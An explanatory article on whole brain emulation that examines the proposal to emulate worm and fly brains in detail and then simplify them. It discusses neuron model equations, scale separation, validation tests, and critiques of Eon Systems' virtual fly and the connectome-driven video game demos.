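# Emulating small animal brains first, then simplifying the models to make them faster

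## The proposal and where it came from

Whole brain emulation is the idea of copying a nervous system into software so faithfully that the software behaves as the original would, and for the same internal reasons. By 2026 nobody had achieved this for any animal. Most people who write about it have the human brain in mind, which is also the hardest place to start. A more modest proposal begins with a worm or a fly, and accepts that the first working model will be slow and wasteful. It has three stages:

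1. Modellers emulate a small animal's brain in great biological detail and validate the result, which means testing it against measurements from the animal that they did not use to build it.
2. They remove or merge detail wherever the animal's behaviour survives the change.
3. They collect the saving. A model that needs a thousandth of the computing can, hardware permitting, run a thousand times faster, or run as a thousand copies, or run at its old speed on a much smaller machine.

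Suppose a fly model divides each neuron into several hundred connected pieces, each with its own voltage, and the simulated fly extends its mouthparts when sugar reaches its taste neurons. A modeller then replaces every neuron with a single unit that only adds up its inputs. If the fly still feeds on sugar and ignores plain water, the model didn't need the pieces to reproduce that behaviour. If it stops feeding, the modeller has to restore some of them. Proponents hope that learning which details matter in a fly will let modellers leave out the rest when simulating a mouse, and eventually a human.

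### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and passes a signal on. It has a small voltage across its membrane, which incoming signals push up or down. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along a fibre called the axon to the synapses, where the neuron meets other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap and excites or inhibits the next cell. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use, which is a large part of how animals learn.

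Real nervous systems differ from this picture in many ways. Many of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Some neighbouring neurons are connected by direct electrical links called gap junctions. Hormones and other diffusing chemicals alter the behaviour of whole populations of cells at once. One of the main open questions about emulation is how much of this a working model has to include.

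A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice, usually with an electron microscope, and trace every cell from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing and people correct its errors. The procedure destroys the brain, so any recordings of its activity have to come first. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that electron microscopy reveals very little about the molecules at a synapse or in a cell membrane, and those molecules govern how strong the synapse is and how readily the neuron fires. Anyone who builds a model from a connectome alone must guess these values or fit them to other data.

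Five animals recur in this field. The counts below for the fly, the mouse and the human come from Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, which accompanied the 2025 report.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | complete since 1986 |
| Larval zebrafish | on the order of 100,000 | images of whole brains; proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | several complete adult maps |
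| Mouse | about 70 million | parts only |
| Human | about 86 billion | small fragments only |

Neuron counts understate how much more work it is to scan a mouse brain than a fly brain. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), its brain has 10,000 times the volume, all of which a microscope has to image.

### The roadmap of 2008

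Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made the case for starting with an invertebrate in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had held a workshop on emulation in May 2007. They saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. They estimated that modest computer clusters could already run detailed models of snail, ant or fruit fly brains, but the anatomical data were missing, because neuroscientists still knew little about the wiring of even modestly complex brains. Mapping a small brain seemed feasible and useful in itself, and the project would also serve as "a proof of concept and a test bed" for later work.

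Their milestones run from a worm with a fixed set of neurons to an insect or snail that can learn, then to a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and a human, each a harder test than the last. Experimenters could train the insect or snail before scanning it, then check whether the emulation remembered the training. Emulating a larger mammal would show how well the process preserves individuality, memory and skills. Biologists had already mapped the worm's wiring, but its neurons are so small that their electrical properties are hard to measure, and the roadmap names freshwater snails and fruit flies as promising alternatives. Recording from the worm remains difficult. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half of its neurons while it is held still, and less than a third when it crawls freely.

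In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures and found that whether small animals would come first without anyone planning it depends on which ingredient arrives last. In the 56% of runs where computing power was the bottleneck, working animal models appeared well before a human one was affordable. In the 35% where neuroscience was the bottleneck, success can come suddenly, with ample computing power already available. These percentages largely reflect his input guesses. Schons now says that, at least for small animals, the difficulty lies in the data needed to set each neuron's parameters, and that computers of the 1980s could already have run simple models of about 2,000 neurons, several times the worm's total.

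The roadmap also contains an early form of the simplification stage. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that early emulations might need finer detail than later ones, because nobody would yet have the experience, or the test systems, to know what was strictly necessary. Two workshop participants thought the first emulations might have to represent the states and positions of protein complexes, while mature ones could mostly represent just neurons and their electrical behaviour. In the chapter on validation, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a way to find out how much detail is needed, which is to build a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, depart from it step by step, and note when the effects become visible. They mean this to show which biological factors matter, and they discuss the resources needed to run emulations in a different chapter.

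### Hanson's scenario

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had attended the Oxford workshop, treated cost-cutting as central. He published the blog post "Emulations Go Foom" on 22 November 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later reprinted it with its comments. The debate was about whether one AI project could improve its product so fast that it took over the world. Hanson addressed this question by considering the route to machine intelligence he understood best, a race to emulate human beings.

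In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups enter the race once an attempt with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, and most of them fail within a decade. Eventually one succeeds by copying as much detail as it can afford, until it has an emulation that people can talk to and that is clearly sane and cooperative. The emulation may still cost far more to run than a human worker earns, so the group then works mainly on making it cheaper. Its engineers cut every corner they can think of, while "checking to see that their bot stayed sane". Hanson expected them to reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude easily, after which further savings would quickly become hard to find. A few insights would bring large gains, but most of the improvement would come from many small ones. Sales would begin when the running cost, adjusted for speed, fell well below the wages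 of some profession whose members were available for scanning.

Hanson offered no calculation for the "several orders of magnitude". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who was his opponent in the debate, objected that savings on that scale would require understanding how the emulation worked. Hanson replied that he was counting from a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary, and he thought the roadmap agreed with him. This makes his estimate more plausible but limits where it applies, because the saving depends on how much unnecessary detail the first working model contains. A team whose first working model already uses simple neurons has much less to cut. Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that cheap emulations would speed up progress further by doing emulation research themselves.

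In Hanson's scenario, engineers emulate a human without emulating any animals first, so they can test the emulation by asking it how it is doing. They couldn't do this with an emulated fly.

### "Detail-first" in 2025

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues recommended a strategy they call "detail-first". Researchers would collect activity recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. They could then determine by experiment which biological factors a faithful emulation needs. Meanwhile, engineers would develop cheaper methods for mapping mammalian brains.

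The case for starting with small animals rests mainly on how much of their brain activity can be recorded, not on convenience. Mapping brain structure is getting easier at every scale, but recording the activity of individual cells is not keeping up, and in large brains it will cover only a small fraction of neurons for the foreseeable future. Even in small brains, no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons at once. If researchers are ever able to compare a detailed model with nearly complete recordings from the brain it copies, they will do so first in an animal about the size of a fly. The report also gives a political reason, which is that validated emulations of small animals would help justify the large sums needed to emulate a mouse.

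The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, posted to the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that human emulation will almost certainly arrive too late to affect the development of advanced AI. But it predicts that experiments on small organisms with complete connectomes will settle how much detail a neuron model needs.

The three-stage proposal therefore combines ideas from several sources. The roadmap comes closest to the full proposal. It includes an invertebrate test bed, a gold-standard model and a table of computing costs, but it does not join them into a plan for making a validated fly emulation run fast. Hanson contributed the motive of reducing cost and the expectation of large, early savings. The 2025 report contributed the most concrete account of how to begin, and its main purpose in identifying which details matter is to guide data collection.

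Much modelling has gone in the opposite direction, starting with simple models to which detail can be added. The whole-brain fly model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 combines the exact wiring diagram with very simple neurons, so any further realism has to be added. Nobody has yet built the detailed, validated animal model that the proposal would then simplify.

### Six premises

Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the writer Nick Szabo's rule that designers of a technology that does not exist yet should list the untested assumptions and say what experiments would test them. The three-stage proposal rests on six such assumptions.

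1. Modellers can model a small brain well enough for it to work.
2. Observers can tell that it works.
3. Much of the detail can then go without loss of the behaviour.
4. Removing it makes the model cheaper or faster by orders of magnitude.
5. What researchers learn from small brains holds for larger ones.
6. What survives the simplification is what matters for a mind.

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports that more than 25 years of attempts to build a working model of the worm's brain, the simplest candidate, have had little success. It argues that today's technology makes the task feasible.

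It is hard to tell whether any emulation works, and simplifying the model makes it harder. Copying everything may preserve abilities that nobody thought to test, but a modeller who removes every part that doesn't affect the test results will preserve only what the tests measure. A simulated fly tested only on feeding, for example, could lose its courtship song without anyone noticing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field still lacks standard criteria for evaluating an emulation.

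The assumption that much of the detail can be removed is similar to one the roadmap calls scale separation, but stronger. Scale separation means that at some level between atoms and whole brains, a model can leave out everything finer and still get the behaviour right. Emulation is possible if any such level is within reach of computers, but large savings require one well above the level at which the first working model was built.

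Estimates of those savings differ widely. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain with simple spiking neurons would take about 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations per second, while modeling each neuron as many electrical compartments would take about 10<sup>22</sup>, ten thousand times as many. The 2026 memo gives a ratio of roughly a hundred for a similar change. Reducing the arithmetic may not increase speed proportionally, because the main computational bottleneck for brain models today, according to Schons, is moving data in and out of memory.

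Someone who only wants a fast fly emulation, to control a small robot or to try out experiments before doing them on live insects, can stop there. Carrying the lessons over to larger brains matters to people who eventually want to emulate a mouse or human brain. Hanson didn't need that step because he began with a human brain, but the roadmap and the 2025 report both rely on it to justify starting with small brains.

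The people who shaped the proposal have given the least support to the claim about minds. Hanson's engineers check for sanity and cooperation, the qualities a buyer of labour would care about. Sandberg and Bostrom list producing conscious states and the survival of a particular person among their criteria for success, but set both aside as too poorly understood to examine. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their scope.

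## Emulation, simulation and levels of detail

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. For example, an emulator lets a modern laptop run a game written for a 1980s console by reproducing what the console's processor and memory did with each instruction. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the word to brains. They used "simulation" for a model that mimics a brain's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues kept this distinction in 2025.

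Sandberg and Bostrom give a mathematical version in a footnote. Let x be the state of the brain. At each moment the state changes by a rule f, which depends on the input I, and a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The computer model has its own state X, rule F and output rule G. It simulates the brain if their outputs agree within some tolerance when the two start in matching states and receive the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as the brain's f, once each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain. This excludes a model that works quite differently inside and matches the brain's outputs only because someone has adjusted G.

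Taken strictly, the definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until the outputs no longer agree. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so brains very probably do. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulated fly should turn left in circumstances where the original might have, though not necessarily at the same instant.

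### The diary

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the person's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues say the model fails because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

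The language model in the example has two separate faults. It was trained on too little data, and it doesn't work the way a brain does. If the diary recorded everything the person had ever said, the model would answer more of the childhood questions correctly, but it would still contain nothing that works like the person's neurons. An emulation built from a damaged scan might also invent memories, as some people with brain injuries do. A made-up childhood is therefore evidence that a model is a simulation, but whether it is one depends on its mechanism, which a tester can't inspect from the answers alone. Similarly, a network trained on videos of a fly could reproduce the fly's movements in every situation resembling the videos without containing anything like a fly's brain.

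### Choosing a level

"The same internal causes" does not specify a level of detail. If a modeller treats the whole brain as one box that turns sights and sounds into movements, there are no internal parts to compare, so any model that matches the outputs counts as an emulation, including the one trained on the diary. If the modeller requires every atom to match, no feasible computer model counts. The word "emulation" is informative only when the modeller names the parts that the model and the brain must share, which is why the 2025 definition includes the phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

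Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, observe that no physical system has a single inherent scale or level of description, and that modellers choose one to suit their purpose. Emulators of old computers normally reproduce the bits in memory and ignore the currents in the chips, because the currents make no difference to the program. However, Sandberg and Bostrom mention that reproducing an analogue video effect may require a detailed model of the electronics. The same emulator can be less detailed elsewhere, for instance by letting the host machine do arithmetic in its own way. A brain emulation could likewise model some parts in more detail than others.

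Some philosophers would reserve the word "emulation" for a duplicate of the brain. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, while a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and runs on the same relevant causal processes. By this standard, all brain models on ordinary computers are simulations, even those that meet Sandberg and Bostrom's formal condition for emulation, because that condition concerns only mathematical structure. The difference doesn't affect predictions of what a fly will do, but it may affect whether an emulated fly feels anything.

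### The ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. They run from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the argument about small animals concerns the four kinds of model below.

| Model | What it tracks | What it omits | Level in the 2008 list |
|---|---|---|---|
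| Firing-rate unit | average activity of a neuron or group | individual spikes | 3 |
| Point neuron | one voltage per neuron, and spike times | the neuron's shape; usually its ion channels | 4 |
| Compartment model | voltage and ion channels in each piece of the neuron | most of the cell's chemistry | 5 |
| Molecular model | concentrations of chemicals or, at the finest, single molecules | progressively less | 6 to 10 |

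A firing-rate unit outputs a single number, the average number of spikes a neuron produces per second. It adds up its neighbours' outputs, each multiplied by the strength of the connection, and passes the total through a curve that limits the rate. Averaging discards the timing of spikes, so a rate unit cannot represent which of two neurons fired first. At many synapses, the connection grows stronger or weaker depending on that order, with a precision of under five milliseconds. The loss matters less in the worm, where much of the signalling is smooth.

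Point neurons restore the spikes. The commonest kind is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit:

C · dV/dt = (V<sub>rest</sub> − V)/R + I

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. V<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage to which the neuron returns without input. R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how slowly charge leaks away, and C is its capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount. I is the incoming current. The first term on the right is the leak, which always pulls V back towards V<sub>rest</sub>. A separate rule makes the neuron fire when V reaches a threshold, then returns V to a reset value and briefly prevents the neuron from firing again.

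*The head direction circuit of two insect species*, a study of how insects keep track of which way they are facing, provides realistic numbers. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts, the threshold −45 millivolts, the resistance 10 megohms and the capacitance 2 nanofarads. Suppose a steady current of 1 nanoampere flows in. Multiplying current by resistance gives 10 millivolts, so the voltage heads for −42. Multiplying resistance by capacitance gives 20 milliseconds, which sets the pace:

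V(t) = −52 + 10 × (1 − e<sup>−t/20</sup>)

After 10 milliseconds the voltage is −48.1 mV, after 20 it is −45.7 mV, and at about 24 milliseconds it crosses the threshold and the neuron fires. Half the current would raise the voltage only to −47 mV, so the neuron would never fire.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their fly model the same resting voltage, threshold and 20-millisecond membrane time constant. A second equation gives the neuron a push for each arriving spike. The push is 0.275 millivolts per synapse and fades over about 5 milliseconds. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if roughly 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike at the same moment. The 0.275 is a free parameter, used in place of the individual strengths of millions of synapses.

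In an integrate-and-fire unit the modeller writes the spike in by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in 1952 how a spike arises by itself from the flow of ions through channels in the membrane. Their equation, based on experiments on the giant axon of the squid, divides the current into four parts:

I = C · dV/dt + g<sub>Na</sub>m<sup>3</sup>h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) + g<sub>K</sub>n<sup>4</sup>(V − E<sub>K</sub>) + g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>)

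I, C and V mean the same as before. The last three terms are the sodium (Na), potassium (K) and general leak (L) currents. Each g is a maximum conductance, which measures how easily current flows when all the channels of that type are open. Each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The gating variables m, h and n are the probabilities that a gate of each type is open. A sodium channel conducts when three m gates and one h gate are all open, hence m<sup>3</sup>h, and a potassium channel needs four open n gates. Each gate opens and closes at rates that depend on the voltage.

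A spike begins when incoming current raises the voltage a little and the fast m gates open. Sodium rushes in and raises the voltage further, which opens more m gates. Within about a millisecond, the slower h gates shut the sodium channels, the n gates let potassium out, and the voltage falls again. When Hodgkin and Huxley's equation was new, computing one spike on a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours.

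The equation so far describes a single patch of membrane. A compartment model divides the neuron's branches into many such patches, gives each its own copy of the equation, and adds a term for the current flowing between neighbours. Modellers commonly make the patches small enough that the voltage differs by only about 5% between neighbours. In heavily branched neurons this means patches of 10 micrometres or less, and Sandberg and Bostrom assume some 10,000 patches for each human neuron, about one per synapse. With separate patches, a branch can produce a local spike of its own, or respond strongly only when two inputs arrive close together in place and time. A point neuron can do neither, because it adds all its inputs together.

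Finer models add the chemistry inside the cell. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse's strength, and a model can track their concentrations in each compartment. Molecular dynamics models, the finest in practical use, follow individual atoms. They typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, while an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect atomic models to contribute indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser ones.

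The finer the level, the more computing a model needs, but the less its builders have to understand. The basic mechanics of molecules is well known, whereas nobody could write down from first principles what a brain region computes. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop on what resolution a human emulation would need, most answers fell between levels 4 and 6, from spiking point neurons to compartments with some chemistry. These answers were expectations, given before anyone had a whole insect brain to test them on.

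### Scale separation

A modeller can leave out the finer levels only if the remaining quantities are enough to predict how they will change. Suppose two identical neurons, both at −50 millivolts, receive the same input. One has been quiet for a second, while the other fired a millisecond ago and its sodium channels are still shut. Only the first neuron fires, so the voltage alone cannot predict what happens next. If the model also records the time since the last spike, it can mostly predict this without modelling the channels' gates. This is why point neuron models include a pause after each spike (2.2 milliseconds in the fly model).

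If scale separation holds throughout the brain, a model can ignore everything below some level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Its light comes from countless atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but a few equations for the growth and decay of the beam's modes predict it accurately without describing the atoms individually. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a model cannot leave the small ones out.

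Some findings suggest that brains are sensitive to small causes. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This is a reason to doubt models that lump neurons together, but it doesn't show that anything smaller than a neuron matters. A finding about synapses suggests that smaller details may matter too. Chemical switches that are stable in larger volumes become unstable below about a femtolitre, a cube one micrometre on a side, because they have so few molecules that chance dominates. The receiving side of a synapse can be that small, so a model that uses average concentrations may be inaccurate there. Sandberg and Bostrom think a model might still work if it used the statistics of the molecules instead of simulating each one.

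Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, answered "Yes-ish" when MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, asked whether he accepted scale separation. He argues that brains have extensive mechanisms that make them predictable, such as sending spikes in bursts and carrying the same signal in redundant groups of neurons. Most small disturbances should have little effect on such a system. He guesses that emulations will work mainly with the timing and patterns of spikes, and include more detail in some places.

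Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains had no scale separation. Any model that left out the lower levels of detail would miss influences on the level it described. Modellers could still build useful simulations of particular phenomena, but the three-stage proposal would fail at its first stage. Scale separation could also hold for some abilities but not others. Feeding on sugar takes seconds, and a model of it may need only spikes. Lasting memories require neurons to switch genes on and off over minutes to hours, and in 2008 it was unknown whether a model could reproduce every form of learning without representing those genes.

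### Koene's objection

Choosing a level of detail determines which parts a model includes, but not what each part does. Finding out what each part does is what engineers call system identification, which means working out the rules of an unknown device from its inputs and outputs. Koene, who helped prepare the 2008 document as a workshop participant, argues that it wasn't a roadmap because it deals almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and never explicitly addresses this problem.

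In Koene's plan, a researcher first draws a box around part of the brain and decides which signals matter. On a computer chip, these would be the ones and zeros, not the heat. The researcher then records the signals entering and leaving the box and fits a function that turns one into the other. Ted Berger, a neural engineer, has done this for parts of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, to build a prosthesis. His functions are Volterra expansions, which calculate the present output by adding up the effects of past input spikes, singly, in pairs, and so on. Koene would divide the brain into many boxes small enough for this method and connect the fitted functions as the tissue is connected.

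The complaint is a little harsh, since Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" and list the tractability of components among their assumptions. But naming the problem doesn't provide a method for solving it, and neither do scans alone. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a receptor they need to respond, yet they look the same as working ones in electron micrographs.

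### A minimum standard

Zanichelli and colleagues wanted a definite test of whether a model qualifies as an emulation, so they defined a "minimal brain emulation". Their web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, down to individual synapses, constrains its wiring.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
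- Its neurons are at least point neurons.
- It operates on the timescale of spikes.

The list of minimum requirements doesn't include learning or neuromodulation (the effect of hormones and other diffusing chemicals), though the authors score models on both. A model can also meet the minimum without being accurate. The authors treat faithfulness separately, to be assessed by comparing the model with the animal.

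The original report counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. The web edition raises this to 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. According to Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the best-known example, the 2024 fly model, has a little over 127,000 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons. That is about 91%, which meets the first threshold but not the second. The model also represents cell types poorly, since all its neurons share the same electrical properties. A percentage suits the worm even less well. A 90% threshold would let a model leave out 30 of the worm's neurons, and Koene points out that nearly every one of them has a job that no other neuron does.

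In his own guide, Schons sets a stricter standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It needs neurons with many compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. A point-neuron model of a fly could therefore count as an emulation under the report he led without meeting this stricter standard.

### When a simplified emulation stops being one

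Under this definition, fitting a function to the inputs and outputs of one of Koene's boxes simulates that part, so every emulation consists of simulated parts connected the way the real ones are. For example, Eugene Izhikevich published a model neuron in 2003 that has only two variables, neither of which stands for an ion channel. In a comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, it can exhibit 21 features of real neurons' firing, against 19 for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. A network of such units could emulate a brain at the level of neurons while only simulating each neuron.

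Simplification makes the boxes bigger. A modeller can replace the channels in a neuron with one equation, then a hundred neurons with a trained network, then the whole feeding circuit, and finally the whole brain. The last step produces the fly's equivalent of the diary model. The model might still reproduce the fly's behaviour after every step, and the error might not jump at any point that would mark a boundary. Linssen and Koene write that accuracy declines gradually as modellers merge the compartments of a neuron, and that there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough.

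One response is to draw the line by convention. Under the 2025 minimum, a model that replaces compartments with point neurons is still an emulation, but one that merges neurons is not. Another response is to say that the simplified model still emulates the brain, but at a coarser level. The formal definition allows this if scale separation holds at that level, meaning that the coarser description of the brain follows rules of its own. Merging detail assigns many brain states to one model state, so the model no longer matches the detailed brain one-to-one, but it can still match the coarser description. Experimenters can check this by silencing the same neuron in the model and in the animal and comparing the results. Linssen and Koene prefer to treat fidelity as a matter of degree, to be measured with batteries of tests and weighed against cost by different users. They add that even a comprehensive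 battery would be necessary but not sufficient.

The three-stage proposal is vulnerable to this problem because its second stage removes whatever the behaviour doesn't need, and a simulation can match behaviour without reproducing the neurons behind it. Suppose a modeller replaces the fly's feeding circuit with a single rule, "extend the mouthparts when sugar is present". The simulated fly would pass its feeding test, but it wouldn't show which parts of a mouse's neurons can be left out, because the rule contains no neurons.

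## How to tell whether an emulated animal works

A model that follows a single rule about sugar can pass a feeding test, so validation needs harder tests. Linssen and Koene define validation as determining whether a model represents the real system adequately for its purpose. The standard for passing therefore depends on that purpose.

Modellers can choose among six kinds of test, listed here from weakest to strongest:

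1. The model looks like the animal on screen.
2. It performs the animal's well-known behaviours in the right circumstances.
3. It predicts recordings of brain activity that its builders did not use.
4. It changes as the animal does when experimenters silence or stimulate chosen neurons.
5. It behaves like the animal in situations its builders did not prepare for.
6. It learns over days as the animal does.

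The order is approximate, because an accurate brain model in a clumsy virtual body would look wrong on screen but could still respond correctly when an experimenter silenced a neuron.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops on the way to clean off dust, and eats when it arrives. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". (In popular usage, to upload a brain is to scan it and run it on a computer.) Andregg did not list the behaviours or say what counted as a success, so the 91% is hard to interpret. For example, if real flies ignore nine of every ten stimuli in a test, a model that never reacts to anything scores 90%.

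Two days later the company described the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It joins existing parts: the 2024 point-neuron model of the fly brain, a separate model of the fly's visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. They run in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, for example, or dust settles on the antennae. The program activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
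2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and spikes spread through the wiring.
3. The program reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons. Most of them are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two types called DNa01 and DNa02 control turning, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others start grooming. A motor neuron called MN9 starts feeding.
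4. Controllers that had already learned to imitate real flies convert these signals into joint movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop begins again.

The brain model only sends commands like "forward" or "left", and the controllers turn them into leg movements, as a real fly's nerve cord would. Eon Systems compares the chosen descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. But a real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and they act in groups.

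A program that groomed when dusty, ate on reaching food and otherwise walked towards the taste would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation, the nonprofit to which Linssen and Koene belong, made a similar objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. A body that can already balance, walk and groom can turn almost any signal, even the output of a random generator, into something that looks like behaviour. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

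Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team demonstrated a related problem by connecting a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked realistically. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its model might also produce a walking fly. He could not tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network because the company had not published the specifics.

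These objections concern what the video can prove, and the brain model still has value. The path from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 runs through the mapped wiring, and nobody programmed it. But the 2024 model had already produced the feeding and grooming responses without a body, so adding a body provides little new evidence for them. The body also adds numbers that somebody has to choose, such as how sharply the fly should turn for a given amount of activity in DNa02.

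Eon Systems acknowledges most of this. It calls the mappings between brain and body "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand" and the visual activity "decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does. The model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and 15 milliseconds may be too slow a cycle for some behaviours. The company also warns against taking the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 model and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the simulated fly was not "a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

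Andregg defended the word "upload" in an interview with The Verge, saying that uploading comes in levels. Linssen and Koene also treat fidelity as a matter of degree. But if any model with some measured wiring counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model was one before it had a body, and so were many ordinary neuroscience models. A company that claims a level has to define the levels and explain how it measured them. Eon Systems says it is drafting such a framework.

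### Flies that play video games

On 3 September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) traces the craze to Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, whose simulated fly flew, groomed itself and looked for food in *Minecraft*. Participants explained that the demonstrations combined the fly's wiring with human-written rules and were not uploads.

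The software engineer Alex Wormuth used the map to play the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons in a model of about 166,700 neurons, according to TechSpot, and the program translates the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons in the hope that the model will learn to avoid damage. In a similar attempt at *Super Mario 64*, Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls, Gizmodo reported.

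In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examines the demonstrations whose code he could find and concludes that most of them do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music, had trained on a single track, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible network to read the connectome's activity, or trained the connectome itself, and Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point" in those cases.

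The trained reader works for the same reason as Brunton's worm-brained fly. A large network produces thousands of different signals, and training can usually find a combination that presses the right buttons, so a network with random connections might do just as well.

Games are also flawed as tests because no real fly plays *Doom*. Without a real fly's score for comparison, even a very good score would not show how accurate the emulation is. An emulation should have the original's weaknesses as well as its abilities. Linssen and Koene give the example of a person with dyslexia, whose emulation should have dyslexia too.

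The male map may still lead to better tests because it includes the nerve cord. Modellers can now try driving the muscles with simulated neurons, instead of relying on controllers that already produce walking. Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential game changer for simulations, but considers a full loop through an intact connectome an unsolved problem.

### Predicting brain activity

Comparing a model with recordings from inside the brain rules out simple scripts, which have no neurons to compare. For example, The Transmitter reported that a connectome-based model of the fly's visual system accurately predicted which neurons in living flies respond to which visual stimuli.

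The largest public test, *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), uses a recording of 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish. For about two hours, the fish watched moving patterns, flashes and other displays under nine conditions, with its head fixed but its tail free to move. A model receives either 4 or 256 past images of the brain's activity, taken about 0.9 seconds apart, and predicts the next 32, or roughly half a minute. Its score is the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity. For eight conditions, the models were trained on the first part of the recording and tested on the last fifth. The ninth condition was used only for testing.

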